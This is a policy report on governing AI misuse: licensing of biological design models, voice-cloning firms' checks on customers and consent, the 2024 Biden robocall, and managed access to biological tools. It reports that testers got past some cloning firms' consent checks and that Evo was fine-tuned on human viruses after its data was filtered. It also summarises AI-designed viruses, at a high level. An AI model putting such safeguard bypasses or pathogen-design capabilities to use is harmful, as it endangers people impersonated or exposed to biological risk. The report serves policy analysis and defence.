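| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Over 10^23 operations, sensitive data, or a claimed capability of concern | CAISI's predecessor would develop the tests | Risk review or testing |
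| Hanke and colleagues | An expected capability of concern, or sensitive pathogen data | Universities, funders and companies | Review before training, voluntary at first |
| Belfer Center, *Deterrence by Resilience* | Set levels of computation and biological capability | CAISI or a similar body sets standards | Testing, monitoring and incident reports |

A second Harvard report, the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, describes a full licence. A federal authority such as the Department of Commerce would have to approve a frontier model before its developer could train, release or significantly change it, and could later suspend or revoke that approval. The report recommends against this model. It prefers that the government license private auditors to inspect frontier developers. Both versions are aimed at frontier developers, not at a university group with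 a small protein model.

Bills in Congress also concentrate on large developers. The power to block unsafe models in September's Senate draft could be challenged in federal court. Stan reported that the senators had not published a text and that the power would apply only to models with the most advanced capabilities, which Reuters attributed to Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes another bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Both bills would create powers to stop a model, whereas a licence makes every developer wait for approval. Most earlier bills on AI and biosecurity failed to advance, and none of those listed in the second Belfer report would have required developers of biological tools to seek approval.

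### What pathogen laboratories can teach

Bloomfield and colleagues point out that society doesn't rely on scientists' voluntary promises to keep live Ebola virus safe. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture, to hold a listed pathogen or toxin. This registration is in effect a licence, since holding a listed agent without it is a crime. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and laboratories must keep inventories and accept inspections.

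Congress began regulating shipments of dangerous pathogens in 1996, after a man in Ohio obtained plague bacteria by mail, and extended the rules to possession after the anthrax letters of 2001. The programme now covers roughly 230 organisations, few enough for officials to inspect. But it can't eliminate the danger from insiders. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters.

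The comparison between AI models and pathogens works best at the beginning of a project. A group planning a model, like a group planning an experiment on a virus, is in one place, has a named leader and usually depends on a funder. The comparison breaks down once a model exists. Inspectors can count pathogen samples in a freezer, and the samples need skilled handling to stay alive. Model weights are a file that anyone can copy without removing the original. If a lab publishes them, everyone who downloads them becomes a holder, and an agency that inspects 230 organisations would have to inspect an unknown number of laptops.

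The pathogen rules also depend on a list of 63 agents and toxins. A report quoted in BABL AI's *AI Report Warns Falling Barriers Could Put Bioterrorism Within Reach* warns that the system works only until a design tool creates one that isn't listed. A regulator of models would have to judge what each model can do instead of checking names against a list, which takes more expertise and leaves more room for dispute.

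Unlike a virus, a model's output can't infect anyone until someone turns it into a living thing, which requires equipment an inspector can find. The second Belfer report therefore recommends a federal licence for sensitive laboratory equipment, with checks on buyers, approval before purchase and a record of transfers. The pathogen programme is a much better precedent for licensing this equipment than for licensing software.

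### The cost to newcomers

Licensing could slow useful research. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study of safeguards against AI-enabled biological weapons, told Axios that open tools and data from universities and research institutes worry her more than the drug industry's, because companies already keep theirs private. Owens (2026) adds in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that restricting what is public risks slowing scientific progress. Licensing would therefore mainly burden people who share their work.

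Narrow triggers could limit the burden on small developers. Hanke and colleagues expect only a small fraction of biological models to need review. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also proposes that the government or a third party supply standard tests, so that each lab doesn't have to invent its own. Some of the material for such tests already exists. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, reused an ordinary performance benchmark as a safety test. They compared versions trained with and without worrying viral proteins, and found that leaving out the data weakened predictions about viruses without unduly harming performance on other proteins. A lab that already runs the benchmark could do much of this testing cheaply.

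But most evaluation methods were built for language models and don't work on biological ones, according to *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a paper for the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Smith, Rose and colleagues judged that evaluations were not yet a practical way to assess these tools. They recommended starting with regular expert reviews and voluntary guidelines, because nobody understood the risks well enough to decide what a law should cover. In Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the biodefence scholar who doubted the MegaSyn result, made a similar objection to the *Science* proposal.

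These objections are strong reasons not to make testing compulsory for every biological tool. They are weaker reasons against a review before training, since reviewers can ask what a model is for and what data it will use without running any tests. A review also costs less, because a lab that learns of a problem while planning hasn't yet spent its grant.

### Capture by large companies

Established firms may welcome a licence if it keeps out competitors. OpenAI has asked Congress for compulsory safety rules that include evaluation before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*), though this doesn't show that it wants to block rivals. Still, OpenAI can bear a fixed cost more easily than a startup can, and the second Belfer report gives this as one reason not to prefer a government licence. The report also warns that a poorly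 funded agency would depend on the firms it regulates for expertise, and that its staff might later go to work for them.

The report's preference for private auditors has a similar weakness. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the auditors have a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. The report suggests that developers should fund the system without choosing who inspects them, and that requirements should increase with a model's risk.

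For biological tools, the point at which a rule applies can also favour incumbents. A rule that applies only before release would cover a university lab that publishes its model but not a drug company that uses an equally capable one internally. Hanke and colleagues would avoid this by having models reviewed before training, whoever builds them and whether or not they plan to publish.

### Code as speech

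American courts have treated computer code as speech, which makes requiring a licence to publish it legally risky. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a government licence before he could post encryption code online. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999 because the rules gave officials too much discretion over what he could publish. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules and the rehearing never took place.

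Courts have still allowed some limits on code because of what it does. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. Model weights are less like ordinary speech than either program, since they are billions of numbers that nobody reads, but the Supreme Court has not decided whether publishing them is protected speech.

A law would probably be safer if it regulated conduct, such as training on restricted pathogen data or selling an undressing service. If it did require permission to publish, clear criteria, a short deadline and quick access to a court would help, and would also make the wait less of a burden for small developers.

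### Developers abroad

National licences don't bind developers in other countries. This mattered less for the largest biological models in 2024, when Bloomfield and colleagues found that 18 of the 20 models that had used the most computation had an author working in the United States. They examined 59 publications on biological models. Researchers working in the United States, Britain, China or Germany contributed to 83 per cent of these, and researchers in the United States to 58 per cent.

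The sample covered well-known models and is two years old. RAND Europe's much broader count found tools from 76 countries. A handful of governments could therefore agree on rules for the largest models, but small tools would be much harder to cover. Bloomfield and colleagues want common standards to stop developers from moving to the laxest country, but they would have the leading countries act first even if that made the rules somewhat less uniform.

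### Weights that nobody can recall

A regulator can withdraw a drug it approved by mistake, but an agency can't undo its approval of a model once the developer has published the weights. Other people may also change the model after the agency tests it. The developers of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data as a precaution. Within weeks of its release, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, other scientists had fine-tuned it on viruses that infect humans. Those viruses were from a harmless family.

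An evaluator would therefore have to assess both what the model can do now and what someone could cheaply modify it to do. That makes approval harder, and an agency that fears an irreversible mistake may refuse too often. The agency could instead approve a model for use through a website but not allow the developer to publish its weights.

A delay before release would be milder than a licence. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, published in July 2026, proposes trial periods between finishing a biological model and releasing it widely. In one trial, DNA suppliers would learn how a new model strains their checks on orders and update their software before anyone else could use the model. This would create the adaptation buffer that Toner describes and require only notification and a fixed wait. The lab would have to wait, but it would know from the start when it could publish.

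None of these rules would affect models already online. A licence introduced now would apply to the next Evo or Pocket TTS, but people would still have copies of the existing ones on their computers.

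## Can voice-cloning firms verify their customers and the speaker's consent?

A firm that runs a voice cloner on its own servers can turn people away without a licensing agency. Before it clones a voice, it can check who the customer is and whether the speaker agreed. One doesn't establish the other, since a man who pays with his own credit card may be cloning his boss without asking, and someone who signs up under a false name may be cloning her own voice. Checking the customer's identity mainly helps investigators find whoever misused a clone, while checking consent can stop the firm from making it.

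### From sign-up to complaint

The simplest customer check is a payment card. ElevenLabs, one of the best-known cloning firms, requires contact and payment details from everyone who clones a voice and uses them to block accounts linked to fraud, according to its *An update on our preparation for elections*. The firm began charging for cloning in 2023, after users made celebrities' voices say offensive things. It admitted that a charge wouldn't always prevent abuse but expected it to make users less anonymous and more careful, according to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes after 'voice cloning' tool used to make celebrities*. A card gives police a lead, but it proves only that someone could pay. An identity document is better evidence of who the customer is, but it costs more to check, creates a sensitive record and, like a card, gives the firm no information about the speaker.

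The main consent check is to have the speaker read a sentence aloud live. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner et al., 2026) describes in unusual detail the version developed by PatientDesk AI, a company that makes Turkish voice assistants. The speaker opens a web page and reads a random sentence, which is drawn from about three million combinations and expires after 15 minutes. Speech-recognition software confirms the words, and another program compares the voice with the recordings that the customer uploaded. If the similarity score is below 0.45, the firm refuses to make the clone.

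PatientDesk tested this threshold on recordings of 13 consenting participants. It reported rejecting 0.5 per cent of genuine readings and accepting 0.45 per cent of pairs from different speakers, or about 11 of 2,460 pairs. The rejection rate is less certain because it comes from only 84 pairs. Half a per cent of 84 is less than one, so the figure can't come from a simple count, and a sample this small can't rule out a true rate of 3 or 4 per cent. The impostors were all real people, so the test doesn't measure how well the check works against synthetic speech.

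A live reading is good evidence that the speaker took part, but not that they knew what the clone was for or that nobody pressured them. PatientDesk also requires a live reading only for "professional" clones, which it trains on one to five minutes of speech. For an "instant" clone, which needs 3 to 30 seconds, the customer only has to state that the speaker agreed. Saygili and colleagues acknowledge this gap and plan to extend the live check to instant clones.

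Firms can also refuse to copy well-known voices, as ElevenLabs does for hundreds of public figures. Such a list protects a president, but it doesn't stop a criminal from imitating somebody's grandson. In May 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, submitted clips of politicians to six popular tools. Value the Markets reported the result in *Tests find AI tools readily create election lies*.

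A firm can mark the cloned audio it produces with a watermark, which is a signal hidden in the sound that software can detect, or with signed metadata, which is a label attached to the file. ElevenLabs adds signed metadata under an industry standard called C2PA. Both marks can help a newsroom that receives the original recording. An ordinary phone call transmits only the sound, so the label never arrives, and the person who answers usually has no software to detect a watermark. Neither mark shows whether the speaker consented to the clone. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes consent procedures, watermarking and tracking of a recording's origin as measures that developers are still exploring.

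Logs of which account generated which audio are useful after a complaint, but few firms have enough staff to find abuse by listening. In January 2024 ElevenLabs had 40 employees, five of them in content moderation, and its users had generated more than 100 years of audio in the previous 12 months (Murphy, Metz and Bergen 2024, *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account*). A hundred years is about 876,000 hours. Five people working 2,000 hours a year each could listen to 10,000 hours, just over 1 per cent, so software has to select what they hear.

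As a last step, a firm can trace a suspicious recording to a customer's account, then suspend the account or inform the police. This works only if the firm receives the recording, still has the logs and can link the account to a real person. The harm has usually happened by then. *V.O.I.C.E*, the 2026 study of synthetic-voice harms, lists slow detection and reactive enforcement among the reasons such recordings do damage.

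### Consumer Reports' test of six products

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published an assessment of six voice cloners. Its researchers chose free or cheap products with a range of safeguards and tried to clone a colleague's voice with each one, using publicly available audio. Brookman (2025), the organisation's head of technology policy, described the results to a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman*.

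| Product | Check on the speaker's consent | Customer details or payment | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Customer ticks a box | $5 payment | Researchers made the clone |
| Speechify | Customer ticks a box | Name, email or both | Researchers made the clone |
| PlayHT | Customer ticks a box | Name, email or both | Researchers made the clone |
| Lovo | Customer ticks a box | Name, email or both | Researchers made the clone |
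| Resemble AI | Live recording | $1 payment | Researchers got past the check |
| Descript | Specific spoken statement of consent | Name, email or both | Check was somewhat effective |

Consumer Reports counted four firms with no technical check on consent. NBC Miami counted five with safeguards that were easy to bypass, because it included Resemble AI, whose safeguards the researchers had also defeated. The table shows that checking consent is separate from verifying customers. Descript had the best consent check but knew little about its customers, while ElevenLabs took a payment but only asked users to tick a box to confirm consent.

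The test used one employee's voice, and the six products were not a random sample, so "four out of six" can't be taken as an estimate for the whole market. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* reports that some firms didn't answer the researchers' questions. Resemble AI told NBC that it had "robust safeguards" against impersonation. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports that ElevenLabs pointed to customer screening, blocks on certain voices, a spoken test to confirm the user's voice and a plan to add signed metadata.

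ElevenLabs' *Safety* page now lists most of these measures, along with human reviewers and referrals to the police, but it mentions technical verification only for professional clones. The company suggested asking users to read a sample text as early as 2023, so it has had plenty of time to extend the idea to quick clones. Meta bought PlayHT in July 2025, and the service closed at the end of that year, according to *Top 7 PlayHT alternatives in 2026*, a page by its competitor ElevenLabs.

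In a second test of Speechify in 2026, the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, and law students at UCLA opened free and paid accounts and tried to clone the voices of a private person and a public figure. They report in the federation's *Draft Complaint* (2026) that the company didn't verify their identity and that its consent check didn't stop them. By then Speechify had added a script for the speaker to read, but this step accepted a recording it should have rejected.

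The testers then had the service read aloud scripts from well-known frauds, including a grandchild's plea for bail money. They also recreated the fake Biden message from the 2024 New Hampshire primary. Speechify's terms forbid deceptive clones made without the speaker's explicit consent, yet the company advertised on its website that customers could "clone anyone's voice in seconds".

This is weaker evidence than an independent audit because the group wrote the document to persuade the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general to investigate. It also covers only one firm and doesn't give a success rate over repeated attempts. Still, the testers did what an ordinary customer could do, and a firm that had read the Consumer Reports study had more than a year to prepare.

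### The New Hampshire robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received an automated call in what sounded like President Biden's voice. It used one of his catchphrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", and urged them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had hired a magician to make the recording, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024). *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* (2024) put the cost at $150. Starks was then a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies.

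Investigators could trace both the audio and the calls. Pindrop, a voice-security company, removed noise and silence from the recording and split the rest into 155 quarter-second pieces. It compared them with samples from more than 100 speech generators and concluded that the fake almost certainly came from ElevenLabs. Murphy and colleagues reported that ElevenLabs suspended the account within days.

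ElevenLabs' own detector initially missed the fake. When Bloomberg's reporters ran the recording of the phone call through it, it estimated a 2 per cent chance that the audio was synthetic or came from the firm. The estimate was 84 per cent for a version that Pindrop had cleaned up. ElevenLabs already required a credit card for cloning, but that hadn't prevented the fake.

Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting Corp., which used another company, Life Corp., to send the calls through the carrier Lingo Telecom. Under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, American carriers sign calls with a rating that shows other carriers how far to trust the number on the recipient's screen. The highest rating, A, means that the carrier knows its customer and that the customer is allowed to use that number.

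Here the number belonged to a prominent New Hampshire Democrat, and Life Corp. had no right to use it. Lingo still gave the calls an A rating, which the FCC said made other carriers less likely to catch them.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under the Truth in Caller ID Act, a law against displaying false numbers. It had proposed a $2 million fine for Lingo in May, and the company settled for $1 million in August. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in June 2025.

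Both fines were for the false caller ID number, so the same law would have applied if Kramer had hired a human impressionist. In February 2024 the FCC closed a possible gap by ruling that cloned voices count as artificial voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts automated calls. Nextgov's *Mastermind behind Biden AI robocalls fined $6M by FCC* (2024) reports that the ruling also gave state attorneys general more power to pursue such callers.

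### What the carrier had to change

Lingo wrongly assumed that because Life Corp. was a familiar customer, Life Corp.'s own customers were honest too. According to the part of the settlement that Commsrisk quotes, Lingo relied on Life Corp.'s assurances about the numbers, its own earlier research into the company and their 16-year business relationship. It did nothing else to check whether Life Corp.'s customers were allowed to use the number in question.

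The settlement, which the FCC called the first of its kind, requires Lingo to:

- give an A rating only when Lingo itself supplied the caller's number
- verify its own customers and the companies that pass calls directly to it
- appoint a compliance officer, write a manual and train its staff

The rule on A ratings is the most useful because it replaces a judgement about trust with a fact that Lingo can look up. TransNexus' *Lingo FCC compliance plan and lessons for other providers* presents this wording as a lesson for the rest of the industry.

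FCC commissioners disagreed about how fair the case was. One argued that Lingo could have limited the consequences if it hadn't rubber-stamped so many calls. Another said Lingo's reliance on a one-page form was hardly admirable, but pointed out that the FCC had never required more. Commissioner Nathan Simington thought the company had probably followed industry standards and called for formal rules on customer checks, according to CyberScoop.

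For mass calling, a check by the carrier is probably more useful than one by the toolmaker. Lingo's check would have worked the same way whether Kramer's magician had used ElevenLabs, used a downloaded model or imitated the voice himself. The carrier only had to check a telephone number, not detect a fake voice, which even the firm whose software made it had failed to do. The calls also had to pass through some carrier to reach thousands of voters, while anyone making the audio could choose from many tools.

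This advantage is smaller for a scammer who phones one family. If the caller has a right to use the number, the carrier can sign the call correctly and the victim may still believe the voice. A message sent through an app doesn't use the system. In these cases a bank may be the last company able to intervene. A Consumer Reports member in New York went to withdraw $5,000 after a call from a supposed grandson, and the teller warned that it was a scam. The member had recognised the voice and didn't believe the teller.

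Voice-cloning firms that sell through an API may, like Lingo, not know who is using their service. Their customer is the company that runs an app, and the person copying a voice is that company's customer. If firms had to identify only their direct customers, this person would remain unidentified. Regulators could require the app company to pass on proof of consent, or require the cloning firm to run the live reading itself.

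### How much cloned-voice fraud is there?

Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to FTC figures cited by the Consumer Federation of America. The total covers all impostors, from fake tax officials to fake delivery firms, and most of them may never have used AI. The FBI's figure for distress calls that year was just over $5 million, which covers calls that can use a cloned voice, whether or not they did.

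The true amount could be well above or below $5 million. Many victims never complain, and those who do can rarely tell whether they heard a cloned voice, a skilled impersonator or a poor connection. Scammers also posed as relatives in trouble before voice cloning existed. NBC found little research on how often such calls use AI, and Claburn wrote in The Register in March 2025 that the share of impostor scams that use AI was unknown but presumably small. Consumer Reports has collected stories from hundreds of people, which show how convincing the calls can be. But it had asked its members for such stories, so their number doesn't show how common the calls are.

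Forecasts aren't a good substitute. Biometric Update quotes a prediction by the consultancy Deloitte that generative AI could raise US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. The 2023 figure is about 14 times the $893 million that the FBI attributed to AI-related scams of all kinds in 2025, so the forecast must cover far more than fraud known to involve AI.

Better figures would be easy to design. Banks and police could ask every victim of an impersonation call whether they recognised the voice, and keep any recordings. Cloning firms could report how many accounts they had closed for fraud. Without such records, nobody can tell whether fraud fell after ElevenLabs or any other firm tightened its checks.

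### Proposals for a legal duty

No American federal law specifically requires voice-cloning firms to verify their customers or the speaker's consent. In 2024 the FTC finalised a rule against impersonating governments and businesses, then proposed to extend it to individuals. By March 2025 the extension had stalled, according to Claburn. In its *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025), Consumer Reports asked the FTC to finish the extension and to hold companies accountable when they knowingly facilitate fraud.

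The FTC could also act without a new rule, because it can treat a business practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. The Consumer Federation of America argues that a lack of checks meets this test, since the people whose voices are copied are usually not customers and have no way to opt out. A successful case against one firm would set an informal standard for the others.

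Consumer Reports has also suggested legislation to stop companies from offering cloning products without basic safeguards. The safeguards it recommends include having the speaker read a unique script, collecting credit card details, watermarking audio and using software to flag phrases common in scams. In September 2026 the Consumer Federation of America published a model bill, the SAFE Platforms Act. The same month, a coalition wrote to Congress asking it to hold companies accountable when their products facilitate fraud. A later section covers Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the proposed federal NO FAKES Act, which concern lawsuits over copied voices.

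The EU's AI Act requires makers of voice generators to mark their output but not to identify their customers. The consent rules in its ban on undressing tools also cover fake sexual recordings, but not an ordinary voice cloner used to fake a call from a relative.

Britain has no specific duty of this kind either, and has put more of the burden on banks. Since October 2024 they have had to refund most people tricked by fraudsters into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so both have a reason to question an unusual payment, whatever software produced the voice. Of the countries discussed here, only China requires synthetic-media services to verify users' real names.

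The Lingo case suggests that lawmakers should specify what a firm must do. The requirement for "reasonable" customer checks left the carrier to guess what the FCC wanted, and a cloning startup would have even less experience to draw on. A rule could require a live reading for every clone of a real person, set a maximum error rate and state how long the firm must keep its records. Regulators would also need to test the checks themselves, because Speechify's script prompt only looked like a safeguard.

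### Privacy, cost and anonymity

To check consent by voice matching, a firm must take a biometric measurement of the speaker's voice, and a store of these measurements would be valuable to criminals. Collecting identity documents creates a similar risk. PatientDesk reduces the risk from voice data by asking for separate consent to the comparison, holding the speaker embeddings only in memory and deleting uploaded recordings seven days after training. A rule could require the same practice, although the police would have less evidence if a complaint arrived after the recordings were deleted. The firm could keep a short record that the check took place without keeping the voice.

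People with good reasons to hide their identity, such as an abuse survivor who wants to publish a story without being recognised, can use a ready-made synthetic voice and don't need a copy of somebody else's. Firms can offer ready-made voices without an identity check and reserve the stricter procedure for cloning. ElevenLabs made a similar division in 2023, when it limited cloning to paid accounts but let free accounts keep using its ready-made voices.

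Requiring a live reading excludes people who can no longer speak, such as a patient with ALS who has only old family videos to work from, or a dead actor whose voice is being restored for a film. For these cases, firms would need staff to review medical or family documents instead. Consumer Reports' suggestion that companies supervise cloning rather than offer it as a do-it-yourself product would work well here.

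Whether identity checks are worth their cost is harder to judge because the fraud figures are so poor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm has 200,000 cloning customers and pays $1.50 to check each one's identity documents, or $300,000 in total. Suppose too that the official figure of $5 million a year for distress-call fraud is right, that the firm's clones account for a tenth of it and that the checks would stop 40 per cent of that. They would prevent $200,000 of fraud, which is less than they cost. If actual losses were ten times the official figure, they would prevent $2 million, far more than they cost. This calculation leaves out other harms, such as a fake recording that gets someone fired.

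The case for requiring a live reading is much stronger than the case for checking identity documents, because software does almost all of the checking. In a live trial, PatientDesk's system rejected the wrong speaker within three seconds, and the firm built it without a frontier developer's resources. If regulators could impose only one duty on every hosted voice cloner, a live reading would be the better choice. Payment details are a sensible addition, but routine document checks are hard to justify until someone measures the fraud properly.

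### Models with no seller

None of these checks applies to an open-weight model running on a user's own computer, such as Pocket TTS, because there is no customer to verify or account to suspend. Organised fraud groups have the time and money to set up such software, so stricter checks at ElevenLabs or Speechify may affect them very little.

Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, accepts that open-source software complicates matters but still thinks it is worth pressing American companies to do better. Many people who misuse voice-cloning tools are probably not organised criminals. In 2024 police in Maryland arrested a school's former athletic director on suspicion of using cloning software to fake a racist recording of the principal. Someone acting on a grudge may give up if the website requires a live reading from the victim.

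This argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how many people give up. The voice check in the earlier hypothetical example was still worthwhile when 80 per cent of the frauds it blocked went ahead with a downloaded program, but only because the example assumed that the check was cheap and accurate. Firms could help test the argument by publishing how many cloning attempts fail the live reading and how many of those customers return with a valid reading.

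Developers can also choose which abilities to publish. PatientDesk kept the weights of its cloning model private but released Antalia-2 Mini, a Turkish speech generator with one built-in voice and no cloning. Antalia-2 Mini has only 7.6 million parameters, yet it made fewer word errors than the company's cloning model in a test of 495 sentences. Anyone can use it to build a screen reader or a telephone assistant, and its voice belongs to no real person.

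## Should access to biological design models be limited to vetted users?

A voice-cloning firm can ask the speaker for consent, but a biological AI tool copies nobody, so its developer can only check the person who wants to use it. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) explain in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that this check matters more than it would for a chatbot, because a chatbot can refuse a request that looks dangerous. A model that works on protein or DNA sequences can't detect what its user intends, so it can't refuse.

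Managed access means letting only vetted users run a model, with stricter vetting for riskier models. This requires deciding which models are risky. The Global Risk Index, published by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) in September 2025, is the most thorough attempt so far.

### How the index scored 57 tools

The index team divided biological AI tools into eight categories, such as protein engineering and the prediction of pathogen properties. Zakaria reports that the team then found the 1,131 tools through the published literature (890), suggestions by experts (196) and a targeted search (45). The team thought 367 of these might be among the most advanced, and chose 57 of them to cover a wide range of tasks, model types and possible misuses.

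It then assessed how much each of the 57 could help someone do harm and how mature and easy to obtain it was, and combined these assessments into one rating.

| Rating | Number of tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action, case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

According to RAND, several of the 13 red tools have capabilities such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Eight of the 13 are fully open source, and 47 of all 57 tools have at least one open component.

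The figure of eight in 13 needs some care because availability counts towards the rating, which made open tools more likely to end up in the red group. Chan and colleagues also report that the index found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to get, and this is a better guide to developers' behaviour. If developers were holding back their riskiest work, the more dangerous tools would be harder to obtain. Some developers do restrict access, such as Google DeepMind, which limits its protein designer AlphaProteo to selected researchers, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts this with other tools that anyone can download.

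The 57 tools were not a random sample, so the result doesn't show that 23 per cent of all 1,131 are dangerous. The team meant the index to show which tools need closer study, and recommended urgent testing of the priority tools, including attempts to misuse them under controlled conditions. A red rating is a reason to test a tool, but it doesn't prove that anyone could cause harm with it.

### Ratings without names

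The index doesn't name the 57 tools. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, when they spent a weekend hackathon trying to work out which American and British rules covered the protein-engineering tools the index had flagged. They assumed the omission was deliberate, since a public list would show a malicious reader where to start, and they didn't name the tools in their own paper either.

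To get round the gap, they built a substitute list of 361 protein-engineering models from Epoch AI's data, but they could assign only 103 of them to a country. The list also left out ESM3 and ProteinMPNN, two of the best-known protein tools, so the findings may not hold for the tools RAND had in mind. They found 18 American and British policies that might apply, but none creates an enforceable duty when a model produces a protein design, before anyone makes the physical material.

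Secrecy also prevents independent scientists from checking whether a rating is fair, and prevents journals and funders from asking the maker of a red tool to change how it shares the tool.

RAND's follow-up project, the Risk Index Observatory (RIO), addresses part of this criticism. RAND is building it to replace a one-off list with continuous assessment. Software will search the web for new tools, and a specialised language model will use their technical descriptions to prioritise them for review by human experts. RAND will publish summaries on a public website and share the detailed ratings with trusted government officials. Developers will be able to enter a model's features and their release plans into a calculator that estimates the risk and suggests safeguards, although RAND stresses that the result does not certify that a model is safe. A lab could learn roughly how risky its tool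 is without RAND publishing a list, but outsiders still couldn't check RAND's judgement.

### From a design to a working organism

Chan and colleagues describe a ladder of abilities in which success at one step doesn't imply success at the next. Predicting a protein's structure is near the bottom, followed by improving an existing sequence, designing a working protein, writing a gene, writing a whole genome, building a living organism and, at the top, building one with dangerous properties.

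The evidence for the lower rungs is strong, because chemists and biologists have made and tested the designs. ESM3 designed a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58 per cent of its sequence with the closest known one. EDEN is a family of models trained on microbial DNA, and its developers reported that 97 per cent of the antimicrobial peptides it designed were active in the laboratory.

The most advanced result that anyone has publicly achieved with these models is a viable virus. In 2025 researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes modelled on ΦX174, a small virus that infects bacteria. They synthesised and tested the designs, and 16 produced viable viruses that differed substantially from known ones. The viruses infected and killed *E. coli*. Viruses of this type, called bacteriophages, don't infect people, and doctors are interested in them as a possible treatment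 for antibiotic-resistant infections.

When Chan and colleagues reviewed the field in September 2026, no published study had shown a new AI-designed human pathogen working in the laboratory. Such a pathogen would have to reproduce in human cells, spread between people and evade their immune systems. A new sequence does not by itself provide any of these abilities.

Other research gives reasons to doubt that current models are close. Chan and colleagues cite tests in which genomes generated by Evo 2 failed to reproduce the long-range organisation and regulatory structure of natural ones. Its viable bacteriophages were also close evolutionary relatives of known viruses. This offers limited reassurance, since a close relative of a dangerous virus may be dangerous too.

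The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes progress up to spring 2026 as steady refinement. Large biological models still did badly on cases unlike their training data, especially at predicting how a mutation would affect a virus. Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* had reported the same weakness a few months earlier. But NTI also found that tools built for one purpose still beat the large models at specific tasks. Poor results from a large model like Evo 2 are therefore weak evidence of what a small program trained on one family of viruses can do.

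Laboratory work is a further barrier. In a randomised trial, 153 novices attempted tasks modelled on part of reconstructing a virus, and those with access to chatbots from mid-2025 did not do significantly better than the others. In a second study, which used biology tasks done entirely on a computer, novices using chatbots were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. These results suggest that AI helps much more with design than with bench work, but both studies tested general-purpose models, so they are indirect evidence about biological tools. A later analysis argues instead that hands-on skills are less of an obstacle than people assume. Models have also improved since 2025.

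AI can design working proteins and, with skilled laboratory staff, working viruses that infect bacteria. The danger of an AI-designed human pandemic is still a forecast. The Belfer Center treats it as one, ranking AI-assisted pathogen design as the gravest long-term threat and lower barriers for inexperienced people as the more immediate one.

A forecast can still justify a precaution if it is precise enough, as the invented figures for a biological tool showed earlier.

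### NTI's four risk levels

In January 2026, NTI published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a detailed scheme for limiting access that draws on interviews with developers, funders and biosecurity experts. Under this framework, the developer first gives the tool a risk level from 1 to 4. That level and the form of access then determine who may use it.

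To set the level, the developer finds the tool's category in a list based on the RAND and CLTR index and reads the misuse scenarios beside it. For a tool that predicts pathogen properties, one scenario is identifying characteristics that would make a disease more severe. The developer judges how far the tool could help with any of them, then considers three factors that may raise the level:

- The model learned from new laboratory data that are not publicly available.
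- It can produce working designs very different from anything in nature, especially if experiments have confirmed that they work.
- It works across many kinds of organism.

There is no points system. Carter and Butchello would like biosecurity experts to take part, but accept that many labs have no access to them and will have to judge for themselves.

| Risk level | NTI's example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
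|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of many proteins or genomes, with no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns a harmless virus used in gene therapy so that it escapes existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
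| 4, high | Learned from high-risk pathogen genomes, validated with new experiments on variants | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

Access through an API has looser conditions because the host can watch for misuse and keeps the weights.

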